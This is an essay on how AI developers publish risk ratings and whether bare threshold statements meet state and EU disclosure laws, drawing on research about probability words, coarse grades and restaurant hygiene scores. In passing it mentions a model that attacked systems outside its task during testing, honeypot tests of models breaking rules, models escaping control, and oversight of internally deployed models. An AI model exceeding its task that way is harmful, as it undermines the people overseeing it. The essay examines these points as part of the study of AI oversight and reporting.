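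Most readers of AI reports have less help than the people in these experiments. OpenAI defines "Critical" in a separate document, so its readers are in roughly the same position as the participants who had to click a button to see the definitions. Anthropic has no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low", as Zvi noted. The climate research suggests that a table of definitions would help readers a little, and that a number beside the word would help more.

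The IPCC's phrases would be too broad for catastrophes, though. Anthropic's estimates for novel biological weapons range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. On the IPCC's scale, the low estimate would be "exceptionally unlikely", which means below 1%. The high estimate would be "very unlikely", but so would a 9% chance of a catastrophe, which very few people would be comfortable with.

Budescu also proposes moving the boundaries to fit how people already use the words. His team derived new cut-offs from American answers and checked them against answers from Australia and the UK. These matched around 40% of the Australian and UK answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's cut-offs. This approach might work for a weather forecast, but in AI it would make "very low" cover even larger risks than the IPCC's version does, so a developer would do better to publish the odds.

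Anthropic's ratings also combine likelihood and confidence, which the IPCC reports on separate scales. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" largely because it had become less certain. With separate scales, it could have kept the "very low" rating and lowered its stated confidence, and readers would have known which had changed.

### One changed word in the press

Most people learned of that change of rating through news articles, which gave quite different impressions of it. Axios ran the headline "Anthropic sees AI risks rising". In the article, Axios explained that Anthropic still considered the most serious risks low, but not as low as before, and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

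SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gave the same reason but described the rating as the chance of "smaller hazards", such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. It contrasted these with catastrophic harms like biological weapons. This description makes the change sound much less important than it does in Axios. The description is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier sabotage reports, which treated such tampering as a possible step towards a catastrophe.

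The Next Web included the caveat that Anthropic's arguments probably still supported the old rating. Someone who read only that article might have concluded that little had changed except Anthropic's confidence. Someone who saw only the Axios headline would probably have thought the models had become more dangerous.

These three articles show how much journalists have to add to a rating before it means anything to their readers, and that they don't all add the same things. If Anthropic had published a probability range for both dates, the journalists would at least have had a common figure to report. Three articles can't show what the public believed, however.

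Readers may not notice the difference between two neighbouring ratings. In the 2009 experiment, most people put some of the IPCC's phrases in the wrong order at least once, for example by giving a higher probability to a "likely" event than to a "very likely" one. They read the phrases in different sentences about different events, much as a member of the public might read "very low" in February and "low" in August.

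### A one-page card against a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make better use of a short document about an AI system than a long one. They recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the population by age, sex and race.

The experiment used two imaginary supermarket systems, one that let customers pay by scanning their faces and one that read number plates in the car park. Each participant read a card about one system and a full report about the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against using that system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, while members of the public wrote to the business that had installed the system. Two of the researchers graded the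 emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each email was based on.

| Group | Email quality with the report | Email quality with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

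All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Email quality improved by more than a point on a five-point scale, and the experts gained at least as much as the public. This is good evidence that a short document can be more useful than a long one, even to people who could understand the long one.

But it is poor evidence for publishing a band alone. The card's band was a coloured bar showing whether the system's risk was minimal, limited, high or unacceptable under the EU's AI Act. The card also listed the system's benefits, its risks and what the company had done about them, the data it collected and how accurate its models were, and it had a code to scan for the full report. Nobody had to write an email knowing only that the system was "high risk", and with only that they would probably have had little to write.

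The grades also don't measure whether people understood the system correctly. To score 5, an email had to make a clear recommendation and support it with varied arguments about topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card set these out under separate headings, so participants may have used it partly as a checklist. They could support or oppose either system, and neither choice was wrong. An experiment on Astra would have to check whether readers knew, for instance, that "Critical" describes the model without its safeguards.

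The card was more visually appealing than the report, as well as shorter. Bogucka and colleagues designed both documents, and some participants complained that the report was dense, full of jargon and short of visuals. A well-designed report might have done better. Other participants preferred the report because it gave them more to work with, and one developer worried that such a simple card might leave something out. The researchers don't think cards can replace detailed reports, particularly when a company must prove it has followed the law.

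A short description may also make readers trust an AI model less. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people without technical training found a short description of a model easier to understand than a longer one, but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading it. Lower trust might be appropriate if the model is risky.

Neither Bogucka and colleagues nor Budescu's team tested a label like "Critical" by itself. Researchers could do this by randomly giving some people only the word, others the word and its definition, and others the word, the definition and the main test results. They could then ask everyone what the model can do, whether OpenAI may release it, and what a hospital should do about it. Participants in the card experiment earned about $12 an hour, so even a fairly large test would cost little compared with training a model.

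### How coarse grades mislead people who know they are coarse

Some evidence on graded labels comes from a hiring experiment in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals* (Pu, Abel and Carpenter, 2026). The researchers gave a maths test to 200 students and recent graduates, then asked 926 people, chosen to represent the US population, to act as managers hiring for an engineering firm. Each manager saw nine candidates, learned each one's gender and test grade, and offered a wage. Managers earned more if their offers matched the candidates' real ability, measured by their maths scores (from 200 to 800) on the SAT, a university entrance exam.

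Each manager saw one of three sets of grades. The first had nine grades, from C− to A+. The second had only B−, B and B+, and the third had only A−, A and A+. The last two sets contain the same information, because each divides the same candidates into thirds. Managers knew this, as Pu and colleagues had explained all three schemes to them. When asked where the boundaries were, managers gave almost the same answers for the A grades as for the B grades.

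They still thought the candidates with A grades were better. On average, they guessed that these candidates had scored over four percentage points higher on the test than candidates with the equivalent B grades, and offered them higher wages, by as much as they would for an extra 12 to 14 SAT points. Pu and colleagues conclude that an A is special even to people who know that everyone got one.

The names of AI bands could have a similar effect. Since OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", the lowest level it reports is "High". Someone who knows that "High" is the lower of two levels may still find it more alarming than Anthropic's "CB-1", which has a similar definition for biological weapons. This is only a guess, because the managers in the experiment were judging people and had something to gain from an A-grade candidate. But the experiment suggests that explaining the scheme wouldn't completely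 remove the effect of the word.

Managers also relied more on what they already believed when the grades were coarser. Before seeing any candidates, they had estimated how good the group was at maths. Those estimates affected their reading of a grade nearly three times as strongly with three grades as with nine. Their beliefs about men and women also mattered more. For each point by which a manager expected men to outscore women, the gap in wage offers grew by 0.32 points with nine grades and by 0.64 with the three A grades.

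In AI, the prior belief is likely to be about the company. A reader who trusts Anthropic may take "low" to mean there is nothing to worry about, while a reader who doesn't may ignore it. The word alone may leave them disagreeing about as much as before, whereas more detailed results would give both of them evidence that could change their minds.

The experiment is less encouraging about exact scores than this might suggest. Managers knew that the test was an imperfect guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.54 between test results and SAT scores. Pu and colleagues calculated how much weight managers should have given the grade, as opposed to their earlier estimate of the group, given how uncertain they said they were:

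| Grades shown | Weight managers gave the grade | Weight it deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine, from C− to A+ | 92% | 25% |
| Three, from B− to B+ | 57% | 25% |
| Three, from A− to A+ | 73% | 25% |

Finer grades made managers far too confident in the test. They treated a test score as the same thing as ability, and readers of a full model report could easily do the same. Astra scored 55.78% on virology questions, about two and a half times the experts' average, but that doesn't mean it is two and a half times as good at virology, let alone at making a weapon. STREAM's requirement to explain what each result means is therefore as important as the result itself.

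Even so, the nine grades led to slightly better decisions. Wage offers missed a candidate's true ability by an average of 22% of the typical wage, and using three grades instead of nine added about 1.5 percentage points to this error. The benefit might be larger or smaller for AI, where the bands aren't equal in size, readers often don't know where the boundaries are, and nobody pays them for a correct answer.

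The EU's energy label for household appliances had a similar problem. As appliances became more efficient, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A. So many products moved into these classes that A+ became one of the worst ratings on the market, though shoppers could mistake it for an excellent one. In 2021 the EU began replacing the label with a scale from A to G that left room at the top for future products.

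OpenAI will need a new scale, as the energy label did, if most of its new models are Critical in cybersecurity. The change would be harder for OpenAI. The energy label also shows how much electricity an appliance uses, so shoppers can compare fridges with old and new labels. AI companies have no common unit for hacking ability, so a model that moved from "Critical" to the second of five new levels could look safer without having changed. The time and cost figures from AISI's simulated network are probably the nearest equivalent, but they only apply to that test.

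### A level without advice

People can understand a warning and still not know what to do. In 2002 the US government introduced a scale of terrorism threat levels with five colours, from green for low to red for severe. The national level was almost always yellow or orange. A change from one to the other gave government agencies a reason to tighten security, but it did little to help someone decide whether to take a train. The government replaced the colours in 2011 with alerts that describe a particular threat and suggest what the public can do.

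Similarly, OpenAI's "Critical" band has definite consequences inside the company, but it doesn't come with instructions for a hospital or a bank. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave such instructions after AISI's test. It advised taking old systems offline, which an IT department can do without knowing which band any model is in.

The comparison has limits, because the US government often couldn't explain a change of colour without revealing intelligence, while OpenAI published dozens of test results for Astra. Terrorism alerts also went to everyone, whereas a security team can be expected to read a technical report. OpenAI could still add a sentence to each new rating about who should prepare and how, perhaps after consulting a government agency. This would take little work and help readers who never open the report.

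Where the warning appears matters too. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied the effect of showing San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review website Yelp. Customers' intentions to buy fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. The researchers then added an alert that appeared only for restaurants in poor condition, and intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert was coarser than the score and used the city's existing cut-off. It presumably worked because people saw it while they were choosing where to eat, and could easily respond by choosing another restaurant.

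Threshold-only statements can therefore be effective when readers have a simple choice to make. An AI company could put a similar notice where business customers choose a model, for example to warn them that a model attacked systems outside its task during testing. The notice would be less useful to someone who wants to know how to prepare for an attack by a model that other people are using.

### Restaurant grades and the evidence that they work

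Hygiene grades are also the best-known case in which disclosure seemed to change how businesses behave. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

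In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspections, restaurants' sales and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. They concluded that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and estimated that they reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B.

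This last result made the study famous. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61% of the debates it identified. But the paper argues that the reported drop in illness doesn't hold up.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. When Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009, they found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading, they found almost the same apparent effect. Correcting a problem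 in the statistical model made the effect in Los Angeles disappear.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their original conclusion. They still find a clear fall in admissions compared with central and northern California, but not a significant one compared with the rest of Southern California. The second comparison looks fairer because the outbreak affected Southern California most, and it supports the critics.

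Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But Jin and Leslie recognised that scores could have risen either because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. They used the fall in hospital admissions to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Without that evidence, there is much less reason to rule out leniency.

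That could plausibly happen. *Fudging the nudge*, an earlier article by Ho, reported that restaurant grades had become inflated in San Diego and that New York's inspectors scored so inconsistently that the grades were unreliable. These inspectors worked for the government and had no financial interest in the restaurants. A company that grades its own model has much more to lose from a bad result, so higher safety ratings would be even weaker evidence that its models had become safer.

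The change in revenue also doesn't show that customers understood the grades. Kim and Martin (2021) point out in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that researchers know little about what people learn from ratings like these. A customer may prefer an A to a B without knowing what the inspectors look for or how much the two kitchens differ. That may be enough for choosing a restaurant, but an AI customer who wrongly thinks that "High" describes a model's quality could choose the more dangerous model.

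Restaurants also have advantages that AI companies lack. People eat out often, can easily go somewhere else, and may find out within days if the food made them ill. Inspectors also return about twice a year. A business that builds its software around one AI model can't switch so easily, and the disasters that the top bands describe may never happen or may happen only once. A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a model's "low" rating was right. Even if the risk were 2% per decade, there would be a 98% chance of no catastrophe in ten years.

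Most importantly, avoiding a dangerous AI model does not protect someone from a weapon or cyberattack that another person makes with it, whereas a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids the illness. Customers therefore have less reason to act on these ratings for their own protection, and in cybersecurity some will prefer the model with the higher capability band because it is better at finding flaws in their own systems.

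Pressure on AI companies has to come largely from other readers, such as regulators, insurers, investors and the companies' own employees. These groups are smaller than the dining public but much better able to read a long report, and they can ask for more information when a rating isn't enough. An insurer pricing a hospital's cyberattack cover would have good reason to ask how long Astra takes to break into a network, because it can't use the word "Critical" in its calculations.

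## Whether a bare level satisfies disclosure laws

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish an account of their risk assessments with every new model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois has passed a similar one, and the European Union has its own rules. All three states let developers define their thresholds in tiers, so bands like OpenAI's High and Critical are clearly legal. It is less clear whether a developer can publish the band and very little else. That depends on how courts interpret a few words, mainly "summaries", "results" and "misleading".

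### What the states require

California's law, usually called SB 53, applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements are for "large frontier developers", the companies above that threshold that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in a public collection of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use nearly the same definitions and repeat many of California's sentences.

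| What a large developer must do | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Describes how the company approaches ten topics, including its thresholds | Describes the same ten topics "in detail" | As in California, from January 2028 |
| Publish a report with each new model | Summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework | The same | The same, in a machine-readable format |
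| Report confidentially to officials | Serious incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | The same | The same |
| Hire an outside auditor | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and doesn't have to report any test results.

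New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, regard the differences between the two states' laws as minor but meaningful. New York's use of the words "in detail" could be one of the meaningful differences. A framework that defines a threshold only as "meaningful" help with a weapon might satisfy California but not New York. However, "in detail" applies only to the framework, so it may improve the definition of a level without improving the evidence a company publishes when it assigns a model to that level.

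Lawyers disagree about when Illinois's reports become compulsory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and audit duties as starting in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 for the reports too. The act takes effect in January 2027 and sets no separate date for the reports. But they must summarize assessments done under a framework that isn't compulsory until 2028, so a company could argue that it has nothing to summarize in 2027. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since California and New York will both require the same summaries by then.

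The states define catastrophic risk more broadly than some developers. The state definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" starts at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could carry out a $5 billion cyberattack on its own would pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition, but it might not threaten severe harm under OpenAI's. A rating of "below High" therefore doesn't necessarily show whether a model poses a catastrophic risk under state law.

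Anthropic has a similar problem. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, but the state definitions cover both. The company's separate compliance framework may fill the gap.

### Three versions of one disclosure

Suppose a company treats a score of 60 on a virology test as its threshold for biological weapons, and its new model scores 57. If the company reported only that "The model did not reach our threshold," it would almost certainly break all three state laws, because the report would leave out the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took.

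The company could repair most of that in 35 words:

"We tested the model for dangerous biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities, and it did not reach our thresholds. No outside evaluators took part. Our safety committee reviewed the findings and approved release under our standard safeguards."

This version has something under every required heading, but it is still a threshold-only statement. The company could instead publish the band with a summary of its tests and scores, or publish full results. The table gives the most likely reading of each version, though a court could disagree. Its last column covers the EU's Code of Practice, which has different requirements.

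| Disclosure | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did not reach our threshold", alone | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The 35-word version | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |
| Band with a summary of tests and results | Passes if it covers the other headings and isn't misleading | Passes on the same conditions if it is machine-readable | Incomplete without an account of the model's uses and security |
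| Full reporting | Passes if it covers the other headings | Passes on the same condition if the summaries are machine-readable | Incomplete without an account of the model's uses and security |

In all three states, a developer can put the required information in a longer document such as a system card. But Illinois separately requires a machine-readable format, and its permission to use a system card doesn't mention that requirement. Even a company that published 200 pages of excellent results might have to supply the summaries in a form that software can read. The legislature says the rule is meant to help people verify claims about models, which would be hard to do with the 35-word version in any format.

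### "Summaries" of "results"

None of the three acts defines "summary", "result" or "assessment", so a company that wanted to publish only a level could argue that the level is the result. California's law gives this argument some support, because its part about frameworks requires developers to explain how they apply safeguards based on "the results of assessments" of a model's capabilities. At many companies the safeguards depend on whether a model crossed a threshold, so "results" there could easily mean whether it crossed the threshold and not its scores.

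The company could also point out that California encourages but does not require developers to match the industry's best practices in these reports. The law must therefore require less than the best reports contain, and a court would have trouble interpreting the word "summaries" to require the full STREAM standard.

There is a better argument that a bare level does not satisfy the law. The requirement to summarize results makes more sense if the results are a body of findings, since a phrase like "below the threshold" can hardly be shortened. The law also lists assessments and results separately, which suggests that a company should describe both what it did and what it found. And the California Legislature directed courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. One of the Legislature's complaints was that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

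The stricter reading is probably right, but it requires little. The company could satisfy it by writing that its model "scored slightly below our threshold on one test and well below it on three others", which is a summary of results by any normal definition. This is much more useful than the bare level because it shows that the model came close to the threshold. But without scores, a human comparison or a margin of error, an expert still couldn't check the verdict.

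The word "summaries" is easy to overlook, but it weakens the requirement enough to give a company a reasonable case for publishing a report without scores. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that transparency alone is not enough, describes the law as making companies publish "the results" of their risk assessments. A report without scores would be hard to defend under that wording.

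### When a true statement misleads

California, New York and Illinois all forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This ban could matter more than the word "summaries", because a company can mislead people without writing anything false.

Suppose the virology test has a margin of error of four points, so the model's true score could be anywhere from 53 to 61. "Did not reach our threshold" accurately reports the test result. A reader would be wrong to infer that the model lacks the ability, but the company hasn't claimed that. A statement that the model was "comfortably below" the threshold would be much harder to defend.

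A moved threshold is a harder case. Suppose the company raised its threshold from 50 to 60 shortly before the release, then announced that the model "remains below our threshold". The statement is true, but most readers would conclude that the model had passed the same test as its predecessors. All three states require a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could therefore change the threshold, release the model the next day, and leave readers unaware of the change for most of a month.

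Whether a moved threshold is "materially" misleading depends on what would matter to a reader. If courts borrow the test from financial reporting, the change would probably be material to a government deciding how soon to prepare for AI-assisted weapons, but it might not be to a customer choosing a chatbot.

The prohibition doesn't apply to a statement the company made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so an honest but careless mistake can still break the law. The second condition matters for Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for known biological weapons, which the company corrected after finding that its filters had been off on contractor platforms. The exception would protect the company if its staff sincerely believed the filters were on and had good grounds for believing it, so an investigator would want to know how often anyone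 had checked.

Legislators added the exception late. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they also simplified the disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest to which the penalties apply, the maximum fell from 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. For the leading developers, it is a far smaller share of revenue. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law also forbids smaller developers to mislead the public, but its penalty sections cover only large ones.

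A misleading level would be hard for anyone outside the company to detect. California's law therefore protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. An employee who had seen the 57 and the old threshold of 50 could report a possible violation that readers of the published report could not detect.

### Redactions and omissions

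The states let developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted original for five years. This improves on OpenAI's own framework, under which readers often can't tell why something is missing.

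But these rules do little when a company has to publish only a summary. A company that blacks out the score in a detailed account of a test has made a redaction and has to explain it. If it instead writes a short account that never mentions the score, it has redacted nothing and has nothing to explain, and the rule about keeping the original for five years doesn't seem to apply either.

Anthropic's February risk report had this kind of gap, since its section on automated research depended on the staff questionnaire that only METR saw. SB 53's redaction rules would not have revealed the questionnaire's flaws, because nobody had redacted anything.

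The rules may encourage vague reports. A company that publishes a detailed document has to justify each gap, while one that publishes a page of generalities doesn't. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to list the main evidence behind each verdict, including evidence they don't publish. Under such a rule, readers would at least have known that the questionnaire existed and how much depended on it.

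### Models that the public can't use

The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use. It applies even if only selected customers get the model, but it does not apply if outsiders get it mainly to develop or evaluate it.

For models that stay inside the company, large developers send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests. California's bill, SB 53, originally required companies to publish these assessments, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. In August, Anthropic chose to reveal that its Model 2 existed and how it had scored on some tests, although SB 53 would have allowed it to give that information, or a vaguer version,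 only to officials.

A bare level is more likely to satisfy the requirement for reports to officials than the one for public reports. Developers have to send officials "a summary of any assessment", but they don't separately have to summarize the results. Officials could receive a page with a description of a review process and a conclusion that the risk is "very low". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, conclude that developers have "significant discretion" over the contents, especially in California and New York.

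Three months can also be longer than the time between a model's first internal use and its announcement. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7, 42 days later. If a company reports every 90 days and a model's internal period begins at a random point in that cycle, there is about a 53% chance that no report falls due before the announcement. Delaney and colleagues would have companies write a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use.

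Delaney and colleagues propose organising the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means is whether a model could cause harm, so a company would report capability tests and how much the model contributes to real research. Motive is whether it might try, so the company would report any misbehaviour and the results of "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to break the rules. Opportunity covers the systems the model can reach and how closely the company watches it. The same headings apply to employees who might steal or misuse a model, but Delaney and colleagues would keep that part confidential because it could help a thief.

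In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask for more specific figures, including how long models work without human direction, what share of the company's internal computing they use, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details, while the public would get a high-level summary. A summary such as "Models usually work for several hours unsupervised, and people review about half their changes" could give readers much more information than "low" while revealing few trade secrets.

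Companies may also be reluctant to write that sentence because admitting to limited human oversight could attract criticism. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that summarizing the facts doesn't fully remove it. The state laws don't list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, but a company that has to send only a summary can leave out an embarrassing fact without redacting it.

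### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU to assess and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out one way to comply, and it binds only the companies that sign it. Other companies must still show that they comply with the Act, but they can do so in a different way.

According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories have to tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and how they expect it to be used, including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or testing other models. They also have to describe all the security measures they have put in place. A level can't convey any of this. Even full test results wouldn't be enough by themselves, because they cover what a model can do and not how the company uses and guards it.

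The Code also defines "use" to include use by the company itself, whereas the Act doesn't specify whether internal use counts. But signatories report this information to the AI Office, so a company could give European officials a thorough account of its internal models and still tell the public very little. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal models a company should make public.

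### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois will require an audit of the evidence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Akerman, another law firm, observes that those two states don't yet have a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework.

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer can pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would raise the question of whether their joint business group creates such an interest. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer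 can require the auditor to read this material on site and take no copies.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the act gives them no clear right to the full report, so they could end up with the same version as the public.

The audit checks compliance with the law, not whether a model belongs in its band. Much of it will concern whether the developer followed its own framework. Delaney and colleagues point out that California and New York set no minimum standard for what a framework must promise, and Illinois has copied that approach. A company that promises to "consider the available evidence" will find it easy to pass, while one that promises to raise a model's rating if three of five specified conditions hold could fail,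 even if it is more careful.

Still, the auditor may have to examine the reported level itself. The audit covers every requirement in the same section of the act, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can't easily decide whether "did not reach our threshold" is misleading without seeing the score, the threshold and any recent changes to either. If auditors read the requirement this way, Illinois will have something close to a compulsory version of METR's reviews. But a bare level could pass every year if they only check that the required documents exist.

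### Compliance in form only

A report that meets a law's wording but does nothing for its stated purpose complies only in form. The California Legislature stated its purposes at the start of SB 53. It wanted the public to have more information about what the most advanced AI can do, and to be more aware of it. It also called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to give people timely and accurate information. New York's legislature used almost the same words.

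*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, says the law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. It describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Some of the people behind the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome: one writer now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives the confidential summaries, and an adviser at OpenAI. The report's account of the law's aims nevertheless fits the Legislature's own.

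The 35-word version would comply only in form, if at all. It contains no information about what the model can do, so a legislator could read a dozen such reports without learning how fast biological capabilities were growing.

The leading developers' 2026 reports are much better than a bare level, but the quality varies within a single document. OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra serve the law's purpose well because readers can compare the scores with those of human experts and with OpenAI's thresholds. Its results on AI self-improvement serve that purpose only partly. OpenAI gave a score for its bug-fixing test but no threshold. This almost certainly counts as a summary of results, but it is hard to call it "objective" reporting.

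Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 has the same weakness, although the figures behind it show the kind of trend that legislators wanted to follow. Its statement that Opus 5.5 had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research is closer to merely formal compliance. But in the same month the company also published its estimate of how much of that research Claude leads, so the public was better informed than the statement alone would suggest.

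The companies' reports aren't standardized either, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom found when they tried to compare them. The states are partly responsible. The California Legislature called for standardized reporting but let each company choose its own thresholds, tests and format. Even if a company published everything it has, readers could still be unable to compare its model with a competitor's.

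The law requires much less than good reporting does. The three model reports from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues scored fell far short of STREAM, but they would probably have satisfied the wording of SB 53, which came later. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that SB 53 as a whole agrees only partly or vaguely with ten principles, including safety and accountability.

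### The case for loose wording

The best defence of words like "summaries" is that nobody knows enough to write more precise ones. According to the Carnegie report, governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. If California had required specific tests in 2025, it might have chosen the easier version of the virology test, and companies would now have to publish a score that might not reflect real progress.

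Even experts who want more disclosure have trouble naming tests that will stay useful. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues recommend that companies report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but warn that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on both. If a law named those tests, companies could soon be reporting nearly identical scores. The law might also encourage companies to train their models for the required tests and neglect better ones.

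This is a good reason not to put particular tests in a statute, but a weaker reason to leave "summaries" undefined, because a law can require certain kinds of information without choosing the test. For any test, a company could state the score, its uncertainty, the threshold, and whether the threshold had changed since the last model. Requiring this would have worked as well for the 2025 virology test as for its replacement, and would have ruled out the 35-word version.

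OpenAI might object that its panel weighs all the evidence together, so there is no single threshold to publish. The law could instead require the kind of non-binding example that Reed and colleagues suggested. A determined company could still choose an example too extreme to be useful, but it would then have to defend that choice in public.

The state laws leave some room to tighten the rules. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of the models and companies it covers, but "summary" is not among the terms it must review. New York's new AI office has a broader mandate. Its annual reports, which begin in January 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the law. The New York act also has a section on rulemaking authority, which might let the state clarify some terms sooner. Illinois's emergency agency will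 start making similar recommendations by January 2029.

California could also do much without a new law. The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the choices the state still has to make. If officials explained what they expected a summary to contain, even in non-binding guidance, a company that published only a level would find it harder to argue that its report was reasonable. Large developers operate in all three states, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. A clear definition in one state might therefore improve reports nationwide.
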